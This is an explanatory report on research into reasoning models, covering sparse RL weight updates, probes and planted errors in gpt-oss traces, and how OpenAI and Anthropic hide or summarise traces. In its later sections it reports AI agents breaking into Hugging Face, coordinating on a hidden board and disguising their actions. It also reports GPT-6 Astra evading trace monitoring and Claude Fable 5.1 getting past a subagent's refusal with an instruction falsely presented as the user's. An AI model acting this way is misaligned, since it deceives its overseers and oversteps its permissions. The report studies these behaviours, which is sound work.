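The result has therefore replicated in a model family with a fully public training history. SFT changed nearly every weight, while reinforcement learning left more than half unchanged, even in the RL-Zero models, which had no SFT. These unchanged shares are lower than R1-Zero's 86%, but R1-Zero is almost 100 times larger, and its figure comes from the looser test.

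Among the nine DPO and reinforcement learning stages in the table, the further the weights moved overall, the fewer stayed the same. DPO and RLVR follow the same trend, so within this family sparsity seems to depend more on how far the weights moved than on which of the two methods moved them. The trend doesn't carry over to other families. Zephyr's weights moved by 0.140% during DPO, about as far as those of the OLMo model trained on instruction following, but only 26% of Zephyr's weights stayed the same, compared with 55% of the OLMo model's.

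Shiromani didn't measure the 32-billion-parameter OLMo models, although their checkpoints are public too. One of them, OLMo 3.1 Think, had a longer RLVR run than the original 32-billion-parameter Think model. Comparing both with the same DPO checkpoint would test the effect of training length better than the ProRL models do.

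## Why the weight changes look sparse

Reinforcement learning left more than half of OLMo 3's weights unchanged, so the sparsity also appears in a model family whose whole training history is public. How much this matters depends on the cause. If reinforcement learning works by adjusting a particular subset of weights, sparsity is part of the mechanism, and finding it in another family is evidence about how those models learned to reason. If the sparsity arises because a coarse number format rounds away small updates, similar percentages may only mean that two developers used similar settings.

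### Training on the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write. Reinforcement learning does this because each update uses the model's own recent attempts. If the model already produces a good answer some of the time, training only has to make that answer more common, which should take a small change. SFT on another model's traces may have to raise the probability of text that the model being trained would almost never have written.

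They also tested whether the weights stay in place because many recipes penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. The penalty made little difference when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, as 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it. The source of the training text seems to matter more, since SFT on a model's own correct answers also left most weights unchanged.

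*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a reason why training on a model's own answers keeps it close to where it started. Suppose a model answers a question with "one half" 60% of the time, "0.5" 30% of the time and something wrong 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the other two in proportion, at 67% and 33%. SFT on examples that all say "0.5" pushes that answer towards 100%. Both models are then always right, but the KL divergence from the original is about 0.11 for the first and 1.20 for the second. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct model nearest to the original.

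They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions in four ways, two using the model's own answers and two using answers from elsewhere. At the same accuracy, the models trained on their own answers had changed less, even when training ignored the wrong answers. This supports the first half of Mukherjee's explanation, that the model's behaviour needs to change only a little. It doesn't yet explain why most weights would not change at all.

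### Training only the weights that changed

To test whether training only the weights that change is enough to reproduce the result of full training, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model, noted which weights had changed, and repeated the training from the start with all the others frozen. They did this with DPO and PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. Within a tolerance of 0.00001, the two final models agreed on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Within 0.0001, they agreed on all of them.

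The match is weaker than these figures suggest. The frozen weights match automatically, since they didn't change in the first run and couldn't change in the second. In the PRIME experiments, about 80% of the weights stayed the same. If that holds here, only 10.5 of the remaining 20 percentage points match, or about half of the weights that training was free to move. Under the looser tolerance, a weight near 0.01 can also move by a whole bf16 step and still count as a match.

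The test scores are better evidence. After PRIME, the model with all but the chosen weights frozen scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and the fully trained one scored 69.8%, a difference that could easily be noise. So the model could learn about as much without changing the other weights. This doesn't show that the chosen weights are special, since another subset might have worked too.

Separate runs tend to change some of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice from one Tülu 3 checkpoint with different random seeds. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance, so a new seed alone replaced about 40% of the supposed subnetwork. In a harder test, they compared a DPO run with a PRIME run on different data. About 59% of the weights that DPO changed also changed under PRIME, compared with 23% expected by chance.

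### How rounding hides small changes

A typical training setup keeps two copies of the weights. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, updates a 32-bit copy, while the model computes with a bf16 copy rounded from it. A weight w in the bf16 copy changes only when its 32-bit value crosses the midpoint between two neighbouring bf16 values, roughly |w|/256 away.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* shows how often updates are too small to change a weight's bf16 value. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, so the optimiser computed an update for nearly all of them. Adam, the standard optimiser, changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight near 0.01 needs about 13 updates in the same direction before its bf16 value changes.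 In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, about 95% or more of the weights were large enough for rounding to erase a single update.

That accounts for sparsity from one step to the next, but a full run has hundreds of steps, enough for 13 moves to add up, so for most weights the moves must largely cancel. For a weight near 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.000001, 300 moves in the same direction total 0.0003, or about five times the gap between neighboring bf16 values. If each move goes up or down at random, the typical net distance is √300 × 0.000001, or about 0.000017, which is usually too little to show. Mukherjee and colleagues described 72% of the weights in a PRIME run as never updated, but a weight that training has moved 300 times can look unchanged in a bf16 checkpoint.

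Two experiments support the rounding explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, whose steps are 65,536 times finer. The models performed identically, but their weight changes were no longer sparse. Zhu and colleagues kept bf16 and raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared, though they give no percentage. In the communication study, learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so in practice reinforcement learning is limited to rates at which bf16 rounds away most of the updates.

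The optimiser matters at least as much. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient and so barely changes weights with tiny gradients. In Qwen3-8B, the share of weights that changed fell from 8.7% to 0.01%, while the average score on six benchmarks was similar (69.5% with Adam and 70.0% with SGD). The comparison does not include scores from before training, so it is hard to tell how much the model learned with either optimiser. The team now attributes sparsity to very small updates combined with rounding, which is close to its critics' view.

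*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found, however, that models learn more slowly in bf16 than in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates survive on average, closed the gap. The updates hidden by ordinary rounding must therefore contain something useful. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that a steadily drifting weight in Qwen3-1.7B takes 50 to 200 steps to cross a rounding boundary, so the bf16 model lags behind the higher-precision copy.

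### Zhu's three steps

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding produces the visible sparsity, but argue that it doesn't determine which weights change. They explain the pattern in three steps:

1. Each update stays close to the current policy, meaning the model's current probabilities for what to write next. Even recipes with no explicit penalty for drifting limit how far one update can go.
2. The geometry of the pretrained weights steers the update away from the directions that carry most of a matrix's content.
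3. Rounding to bf16 hides the smallest changes, so the weights that the update mostly avoids look untouched.

The second step needs some explanation. A weight matrix W turns one vector into another, and it is always possible to write it as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, v, multiplies it by a strength, σ, and outputs the result along another direction, u. The directions v and u are called singular directions. The pieces with the largest σ account for most of the matrix, and changing them tends to change the output a lot. An update that has to keep the model's behaviour nearly the same can therefore make larger changes along the directions with smaller σ.

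To apply this to individual weights, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from its strongest pieces alone and called the largest entries of the rebuilt matrix "principal weights". In models trained with reinforcement learning, the visible changes fell on principal weights less often than chance would predict, and on small weights more often. Reinforcement learning also rotated the strongest directions very little, much less than SFT did. But a very small update can't rotate those directions much wherever it points, so update size could explain at least part of this difference.

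Zhu et al. also compared five models trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and recipes. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. The average was 0.58 for one matrix in the middle of the model, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Converted roughly to Mukherjee's measure, that is 73%, compared with 60% by chance. This overlap is far lower than it would be if every run changed the same weights. The five runs also may not be fully independent, since two are versions of NVIDIA's ProRL.

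One test changes the geometry of the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Rotating one matrix in an attention layer and applying a matching rotation to the next changes every number in both matrices, but the rotations cancel, so the layer computes exactly what it did before. Zhu and colleagues did this to two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, also shuffling the attention heads in one of them, and then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in all the others.

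The location of the changes therefore depends on the pretrained weight values, not just on the layer's function or the training data. But the test can't separate the second step from the third. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its weights are small, and changes to small weights are easier to see because bf16 has finer steps for them. That effect alone could make separate runs agree on where the changes are, and a rotation would then destroy the agreement. Principal weights tend to be large, so the finding about them has the same problem.

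An experiment with frozen weights partly avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on counting visible changes. Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distill several times, each time letting only some weights change. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
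| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest scores, as the theory predicts. The model's output probabilities also drifted from the starting model's more slowly than under full training. The gaps are small, though, and training a random three quarters of the weights came within about two points of full training. Training only the small weights worked slightly better than training only the non-principal ones, so weight size could still explain much of the pattern.

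Zhu and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each matrix. A variant called PiSSA starts the add-on from the matrix's strongest singular directions. PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA in two models, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates. This supports the second step, since a preference for small weights wouldn't obviously make training along the strong directions unstable.

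### The same weights, changed by unrelated amounts

Wu and colleagues found that separate reinforcement learning runs aren't easy to combine, though it might be possible if the runs all learned the same mechanism. They compared the weight changes from two runs, layer by layer, and got cosine similarities near zero.

This doesn't contradict the overlap between runs, because overlap ignores the size and sign of each change. Suppose that two runs change the same four weights, in some small unit, by these amounts:

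- Run A: +2, −1, +1, −2
- Run B: +1, +2, −2, −1

The overlap is 100%, but the cosine similarity is zero because the products of the matching entries (2, −2, −2 and 2) add up to zero. If you know which weights run A changed, you know which ones run B changed, but not how it changed them.

Wu's figures for two 7-billion-parameter models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B are similar. One run changed 14.3% of the weights, the other changed 23.3%, and 11.5% changed in both. So about 81% of the weights that changed in the first run also changed in the second, compared with the 23% expected by chance. Of the shared weights, 49% moved in opposite directions, close to the half expected by chance.

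The weight changes in DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, both trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter distill, also overlap heavily, but only about 10% of the weights that changed in both moved in opposite directions. The two models come from largely the same team and may have some training in common. They are also among the five models in Zhu's comparison, which is another reason to treat its 0.58 with some caution.

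Wu and colleagues then merged models by averaging their weights. The two 7B models trained with reinforcement learning had scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH, but their average scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model they both started from. Merging two SFT models with the same starting point raised the GSM8K score from about 86% for each to 94.2%. Wu and colleagues also designed a merging method for reinforcement learning that keeps the more influential of two opposing changes. The resulting model scored 70.8% on MATH, much better than plain averaging but still no better than the starting model.

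They conclude that each run finds its own fragile shortcut. But unrelated changes don't fully explain the damage. Averaging keeps half of each change, which should produce a partly trained model, not one worse than the starting model. Scoring errors may explain part of the apparent damage. DeepCoder scored 4.8% on GSM8K's grade-school questions and 57.3% on the much harder MATH, which suggests that the scoring often missed its answers. Two different pairs of merged 1.5B models also have identical scores on both benchmarks, to two decimal places, so at least one entry is probably a mistake. The cosine similarities are more reliable because they don't depend on this scoring.

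### Where on-policy distillation falls

In on-policy distillation, the model trains on its own responses, as in RLVR, but a teacher scores every token, so the model gets as much feedback as in SFT. Training for the smaller Qwen3 models included this method. If training on its own text were enough to make a model's weight changes sparse, on-policy distillation should produce sparse changes too, as RLVR does.

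It falls in between. In Qwen3-8B it left about half of the weights unchanged, more than SFT and fewer than RLVR. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, from June 2026, found it in the middle on Zhu's other measurements too:

| Measurement | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|

| Rotation of the strongest directions, in a typical layer | More than 10° | About 1° | Less than 0.5° |
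| Share of visible changes that fall on the smallest 30% of weights | 32% | 54% | 73% |

The share of unchanged weights stays between 48.6% and 57.1% across other teachers, student sizes and a set of coding problems. So both the source of the text and the amount of feedback matter. The total change was also much larger than in RLVR, and a larger change would by itself push more weights past the rounding threshold. The last row fits this too, since smaller updates should confine the visible changes more to small weights.

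The changes from on-policy distillation settled early into a few directions in each matrix, which is harder to explain by rounding. Restricting further training to 16 of those directions did no harm, while the same restriction made SFT clearly worse. RLVR took longer to settle into its final directions, so on-policy distillation isn't simply a midpoint between SFT and RLVR.

### What would have to recur in another family

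The percentage of unchanged weights is the easiest thing to look for but the least informative, because it depends on the optimiser, the learning rate, the number format and the length of training. Two families could have the same percentage but different mechanisms, or their percentages could differ only because one developer used SGD.

The location of the changes would be more interesting. Different families have different matrices, so the changes can't recur at the same positions, but they could have the same relation to each matrix's geometry. Zhu and colleagues saw similar striped patterns of changed weights in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, but they haven't ruled out that small weights account for most of this pattern. OLMo 3 would allow a cleaner test because its five RL-Zero models all started from the same 7-billion-parameter base. Researchers could limit the comparison to weights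 of similar size. If the five runs still changed many of the same weights and still avoided the strongest directions, differences in rounding would no longer be a good explanation.

Claims about reasoning depend most on how the weight changes affect behaviour. To test this, researchers could predict from the base model which weights reinforcement learning will change, train only those, and compare the result with training the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar magnitude. Zhu's frozen-weight experiment comes closest, but it covers only one small distilled model and didn't match the random weights by magnitude. None of these studies connects the changed weights to backtracking or to the sentences that determine an answer, so even a perfect match in sparsity would not show that two models reason in the same way.

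## gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed reasoning models

Outsiders can't examine the weights of OpenAI's o-series. The closest open model is gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained with related methods. How much a result in gpt-oss suggests about the closed models depends on how much of the training they share, and OpenAI has published little about that.

### What OpenAI states about gpt-oss

In the model card, OpenAI attributes the models' ChatGPT-like "personality" to reinforcement learning techniques similar to o3's. It also reports a more direct link to its closed models, having trained gpt-oss-120b further with the o-series' own reinforcement learning software to find out whether an attacker could make the model dangerous. OpenAI says this software adds capabilities "while preserving the model's reasoning behavior", but it did not release the resulting models.

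The word "similar" is imprecise, because the card doesn't identify the reinforcement learning algorithm, the details of the rewards or the number of steps. It gives a compute figure of 2.1 million NVIDIA H100 hours for gpt-oss-120b, but no separate figure for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI trained both models to work at low, medium or high reasoning effort, which a developer sets with a line in the system prompt. Higher effort means longer traces on average, but how much this helps depends on the task. These are gpt-oss-120b's scores without tools:

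| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |

OpenAI also says that it put no "direct optimization pressure" on the traces of either model. Its earlier research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. The traces can therefore contain made-up or unsafe material, and OpenAI advises developers not to show users unfiltered traces.

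The word "direct" matters because rewarding a right answer also reinforces the trace that led to it, and because OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules. Still, this differs from R1's training, where DeepSeek chose the first example traces partly because they contained reflection. If gpt-oss often writes "wait", OpenAI probably didn't reward it for sounding reflective, but the model could have learned the habit from example traces, if there were any.

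Even if OpenAI released an earlier checkpoint, a count of changed weights would not be comparable with R1-Zero's 86%. More than 90% of the parameters are in the models' experts, and OpenAI post-trained the models with these weights stored at about 4.25 bits each. That format is far coarser than bf16, so rounding would hide many more small changes.

### Answers that probes can read early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early in a trace a model's final answer becomes predictable. They used gpt-oss-120b at high effort, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and four Qwen distills of R1. The questions were multiple choice, so there were only four possible answers. They cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

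1. A probe, trained on the model's activations, predicts the answer from the text so far.
2. The model itself has to answer immediately.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and predicts which answer the first model is heading for, or declines to guess.

The probe had to combine information from many tokens. In R1, a simple probe that used one token at a time averaged 32% accuracy, compared with about 28% by chance, while the combined probe averaged 88%. The final answer evidently can't be read from a fixed direction at every token.

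On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the first two methods predicted the answer well from early in the trace, and Gemini caught up later. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. On GPQA Diamond, the three methods improved at more similar rates. The table gives the average difference between the rate at which each internal method's accuracy rose and the rate for Gemini, with 0 meaning equal rates.

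| Model and test | Probe against Gemini | Immediate answer against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| R1-0528, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1 and gpt-oss look alike on MMLU, the easier test, but on GPQA the difference nearly vanishes in R1 and remains substantial in gpt-oss. The gpt-oss probe transferred poorly from MMLU to GPQA, averaging 51% accuracy compared with 68% for R1's. That doesn't fully explain the contrast between the models, because their immediate answers, which need no probe, show it too.

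Some of the lag on MMLU arises because Gemini was instructed not to solve the question and to decline if in doubt, and such a cautious reader of the trace will always lag. Even so, much of the later reasoning seems unnecessary on these questions. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy, and gpt-oss could also stop early with little loss of accuracy. OpenAI's own scores also suggest this, since moving from low to high effort adds only 4 points on MMLU but 42 on AIME 2025.

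Thought anchors are therefore unlikely to turn up in gpt-oss on easy questions like these, where its answer is rarely in doubt.

### Backtracking and confidence in gpt-oss

*Reasoning Theater* also has the closest gpt-oss counterpart to the link between confidence and backtracking that Cheng and colleagues measured in OLMo 3 and Qwen3. The study used Gemini to label three kinds of "inflection" in the MMLU traces: backtracks, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. It then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

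| Model | High-confidence traces | Inflections per paragraph, high confidence | Inflections per paragraph, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

In both models, inflections were about half as common when confidence stayed high. The pattern holds for backtracks alone, which in gpt-oss occurred 0.007 times per paragraph when confidence stayed high and 0.016 times when it did not. The result has therefore replicated in models from two developers, but the paper used no intervention to test whether low confidence causes backtracking. Harder questions could produce both the low confidence and the backtracking.

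The abstract overstates this result by describing inflections as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The overall rates imply that roughly 15% of R1's inflections and 10% of gpt-oss's came from the high-confidence traces. Those percentages are small partly because these traces contained only about 28% of R1's paragraphs and 16% of gpt-oss's.

Boppana and colleagues also examined the timing of gpt-oss's reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, a reconsideration appeared within ten paragraphs of a shift 59% of the time, compared with 35% where there had been no shift. On GPQA, the relationship reversed. They conclude that no simple local pattern connects the two, which is fair because the results also changed with the window and threshold they chose.

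gpt-oss had more than twice as many inflections per paragraph as R1 (0.089 against 0.038). That doesn't mean it backtracks more overall. Its traces are much shorter, and a count per paragraph depends on how a model lays out its text.

### Planted errors in addition

A probe can show that an answer is predictable, but not whether the model uses the steps it writes. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested whether gpt-oss-20b uses its written steps when it adds three-digit numbers. To add 204 and 443, the model typically splits 443 into 400, 40 and 3, adds them one at a time and copies the total into its answer. The team generated 256 traces in exactly this format, changed a number in one step and checked what came next.

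On average, the next number was consistent with the altered one only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the total, it gave the altered total about half the time and the original total the other half. Kang and colleagues infer that when the model gave the original total, it had already worked out its answer independently of the trace. That inference goes a little too far, because the model could still use the question and the unaltered steps.

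gpt-oss then continued writing after the planted error. In 73.3% of 60 hand-checked cases, it openly corrected the mistake, with lines such as "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212". In 3.3%, it carried the error through to the answer. In the remaining 23.3%, it either reached the right answer by an odd route or ignored its own working. When a language model labelled 3,072 cases, the share of corrections was lower (66.6%) and the share of errors carried through was higher (11.7%). gpt-oss therefore does backtrack, in words much like R1's, at least after a planted mistake.

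The most useful experiment examines how the model processes the error internally. For one addition step, the team recorded the attention heads' pattern in ordinary runs on other problems, then imposed the same pattern on the model while it read an altered trace.

| Attention pattern | Next number follows the altered one |
|---|---|
| The model's own response to the altered trace | 21.1% |
| Forced, from other altered traces | 14.7% |
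| Forced, from ordinary traces | 73.3% |

The middle row is a good control because it shows that forcing a pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the altered number. This is probably because gpt-oss detects the mismatch and shifts its attention away from the wrong number. Altering the activations in layers 5 to 19 of 24, instead of the text, also made the model follow the change more often. Changes in earlier layers may leave the model time to compensate, while changes in later layers probably come after it has computed the number.

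This is a problem for anyone who tests a step by editing it, because the step may matter in an ordinary trace but stop mattering once a researcher changes it. It may also explain why, in *Thought Branches*, models often ignored handwritten sentences that didn't fit their context. Resampling is less prone to this problem because the model writes its own replacement. But gpt-oss can do three-digit addition without a trace, so it may have more alternative ways to reach the answer here than on hard problems.

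### Checking moves in the Tower of Hanoi

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a paper at ICML 2026, used a harder task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. In the classic puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b both solved about 95% of the problems. The traces fell into six main patterns, including systematic search, spotting an analogy and planning with human-like strategies.

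The study focused on the strategic passages, where the model often verifies its own work. Correcting a mistaken verification or corrupting a correct one affected whether the final solution was right, which is causal evidence that the content of these checks matters in gpt-oss.

This result seems to conflict with *Backtracking is Decorative*, which found that removing about half of the backtracking left accuracy unchanged. But the two experiments differ, because deleting a check that would have passed doesn't lower accuracy, while replacing it with a false one gives the model wrong information to work from. A check can also pass without any backtracking.

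Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, and each layer uses four experts per token, out of 32 in the smaller model and 128 in the larger. The paper then used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular component, and found a small set of experts with strong effects on verification. Combining their outputs could induce verification.

This is the closest gpt-oss result to the backtracking direction in the R1 distill of Llama, since in both cases adding something to the activations causes a kind of rechecking. But the behaviours and the components differ. QwQ and the R1 distills have no experts, so the same components can't be found in them. A fairer comparison would take a difference of means at the tokens before backtracking in gpt-oss, then test whether the resulting vector overlaps with what these experts write to the residual stream.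 Zhang and colleagues steered attention heads in gpt-oss-20b, so their work doesn't provide this comparison either.

### What users of the closed models see

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see a model-written summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, developers who used o1 through the API didn't get even the summary, although they paid for every hidden token.

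ChatGPT still showed summaries of its reasoning in May 2026. By then, the API also returned the raw trace in encrypted form, as Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes. A summary can't replace the trace in this kind of research because it may omit a recheck that changed nothing, and the model didn't continue from the summary's sentences.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the traces. It wanted to monitor them for signs of problems such as manipulation, and it thought this required letting the model express its thoughts unaltered. It therefore ruled out training the model to make its traces comply with policy or please users, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

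The same post describes teaching o1 safety rules and how to reason about them, so o1's traces were deliberately shaped to some extent. OpenAI seems to distinguish between teaching a model to reason about rules and penalising what it writes in its trace. The wording of the gpt-oss card fits that distinction, but neither document describes the training in enough detail for an outsider to check where OpenAI separates the two.

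By 2026 the concern had shifted to whether models could control their own traces. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this limitation as reassuring for safety. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controlled its trace better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well the trace can be monitored.

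Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which it was instructed to do so, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, the more control a model has over its reasoning trace, the less researchers can learn about its internal processes by counting how often it writes "wait".

Astra may also have a different architecture. A news report claimed that it uses recurrent depth, running the same layers several times before producing each token. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that this wouldn't remove the visible trace, but could let the model write fewer intermediate steps and do more of the computation in its activations. A larger model could have the same effect. In either case, individual sentences in the trace might affect the answer less than they do in a small R1 distill.

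### How much reinforcement learning?

OpenAI has reported that its reasoning models improve with more reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed almost no figures for how much computing power this takes. The o1 post shows AIME accuracy rising smoothly with the computing power used for reinforcement learning. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the computing power. OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct mistakes and to try another approach when the current one fails.

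The Astra system card, published two years later, describes the training of OpenAI's reasoning models in much the same terms. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no figures. OpenAI also disclosed that it held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it strengthened its safeguards, so it planned to scale up further, though the scale it started from is unknown.

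DeepSeek published the number of training steps, questions and attempts for R1-Zero. OpenAI has not published these figures for the o-series, so outsiders cannot tell whether its models had several times as much reinforcement learning as R1 or several hundred times as much. OpenAI also has not published the learning rate or number format, which strongly affect how sparse the weight changes look.

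### Raw traces in public view

OpenAI selected the traces it included in the o1 post, which came from o1-preview's work on a few difficult problems. It also selected the trace excerpts it later added to the Astra card to illustrate how the model reasons about being graded.

Outside evaluators have seen far more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave three investigators access to about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

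The quoted traces are terse and sometimes exclamatory. An agent that found others on a hidden message board wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another, which was organising the work, wrote "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." The agents' English drops articles and verbs, and the investigators weren't sure what some passages meant. R1 and its distills, by contrast, tend to write in full, conversational sentences, such as "Wait, let me check my calculations again."

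One possible reason is that DeepSeek worked to make R1's traces more readable than R1-Zero's. If OpenAI does little to shape the style of its traces, long reinforcement learning might produce a private shorthand. But the tasks also differ, since these agents spent days on hacking rather than minutes on a mathematics problem. gpt-oss falls in between, since its addition traces are clipped ("So we need to do the addition stepwise") but easy to read.

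The excerpts can't show how often the closed models backtrack, because METR picked passages that explained why agents joined the attack and how they cooperated. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. A paraphrase may drop the "hmm" or "wait" that a researcher would count. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised, so even the originals were an imperfect record of what happened.

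### The three findings in OpenAI's models

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of the three findings on an o-series model or one of its GPT successors. OpenAI has the weights, traces and checkpoints to run all three tests, but it doesn't appear to have released any activation measurements from these models that relate to backtracking or decisive sentences. In the Astra card, OpenAI stresses the need for auditing methods beyond reading the trace.

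| Finding | Evidence from gpt-oss | Evidence from the o-series and later GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| A direction makes the model backtrack | Steering attention heads shortens responses; certain experts induce verification. No test of a difference-of-means backtracking vector | OpenAI's description of the behaviour; no published intervention |
| A few sentences largely fix the answer | Edits to sums and verifications can change later steps or the solution. No resampling study | No published test |
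| Reinforcement learning changes a fraction of the weights | No earlier checkpoint to compare | No published count |

The gap in the second row is the easiest to fill because gpt-oss has public weights and full traces. Researchers could run the original thought-anchor experiment on it at each effort level, using problems it solves about half the time.

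## What Anthropic has published about Claude's reasoning

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but publishes studies of what happens inside its models. Outsiders therefore have some evidence about Claude's internals, though they can't rerun most of the experiments. They also see much less of Claude's reasoning than they did in early 2025.

### From full traces to empty ones

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was Anthropic's first model with a long reasoning trace, which users could read in raw form. Anthropic warned at the time that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss" in the trace. It also worried that attackers could study the traces to find ways around Claude's safeguards, and that a model might reason differently if it learned in training that its thoughts would be displayed.

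Three months later, with Claude 4, Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense long traces. It said then that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need this. AWS's *Extended thinking*, the documentation for Claude on Amazon's cloud service, told customers who wanted the full text to contact their account team.

| Model | What the API returns |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The full trace |
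| Claude 4 models, up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A summary by default, with more detail in the first few lines |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Nothing readable by default; a summary on request |
| Claude 5 and later, including Fable 5.2 | Nothing readable by default; a summary on request |

Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, gives the current rules. No setting returns Claude's raw reasoning trace. A developer who asks Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction".

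The summaries are no better than OpenAI's for studying backtracking, since a different model writes them and Claude never sees them.

Outsiders also can't resample a Claude trace by cutting it after its thirteenth sentence and generating 100 new endings, as Bogdan and colleagues did with the Qwen distill of R1. Along with the summary or the empty block, the API returns an encrypted copy of the full trace, and the developer has to send that copy back unchanged when the conversation continues. Anthropic's server rebuilds the reasoning from it and ignores any text the developer has typed into an empty block.

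Outsiders can still estimate a trace's length, because Anthropic bills for every token of it, and see how the length changes with the effort setting. With Opus 5, they can also compare answers with and without thinking at all but the two highest effort levels. They can't do this with Fable 5.2 because its thinking is always on.

Anthropic publishes short excerpts of raw traces. One comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 had asked a subagent, a second copy working under it, to post a code review, and the subagent refused to do so without direct orders from the user. "It refused because a peer's message isn't consent," Fable 5.1 wrote in its trace. It then started a new subagent with an instruction presented as the user's own words. The trace explains the action well, but Anthropic picked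 the excerpt to illustrate a type of misbehaviour, so it can't show how often traces are this informative.

### Training that touched the trace

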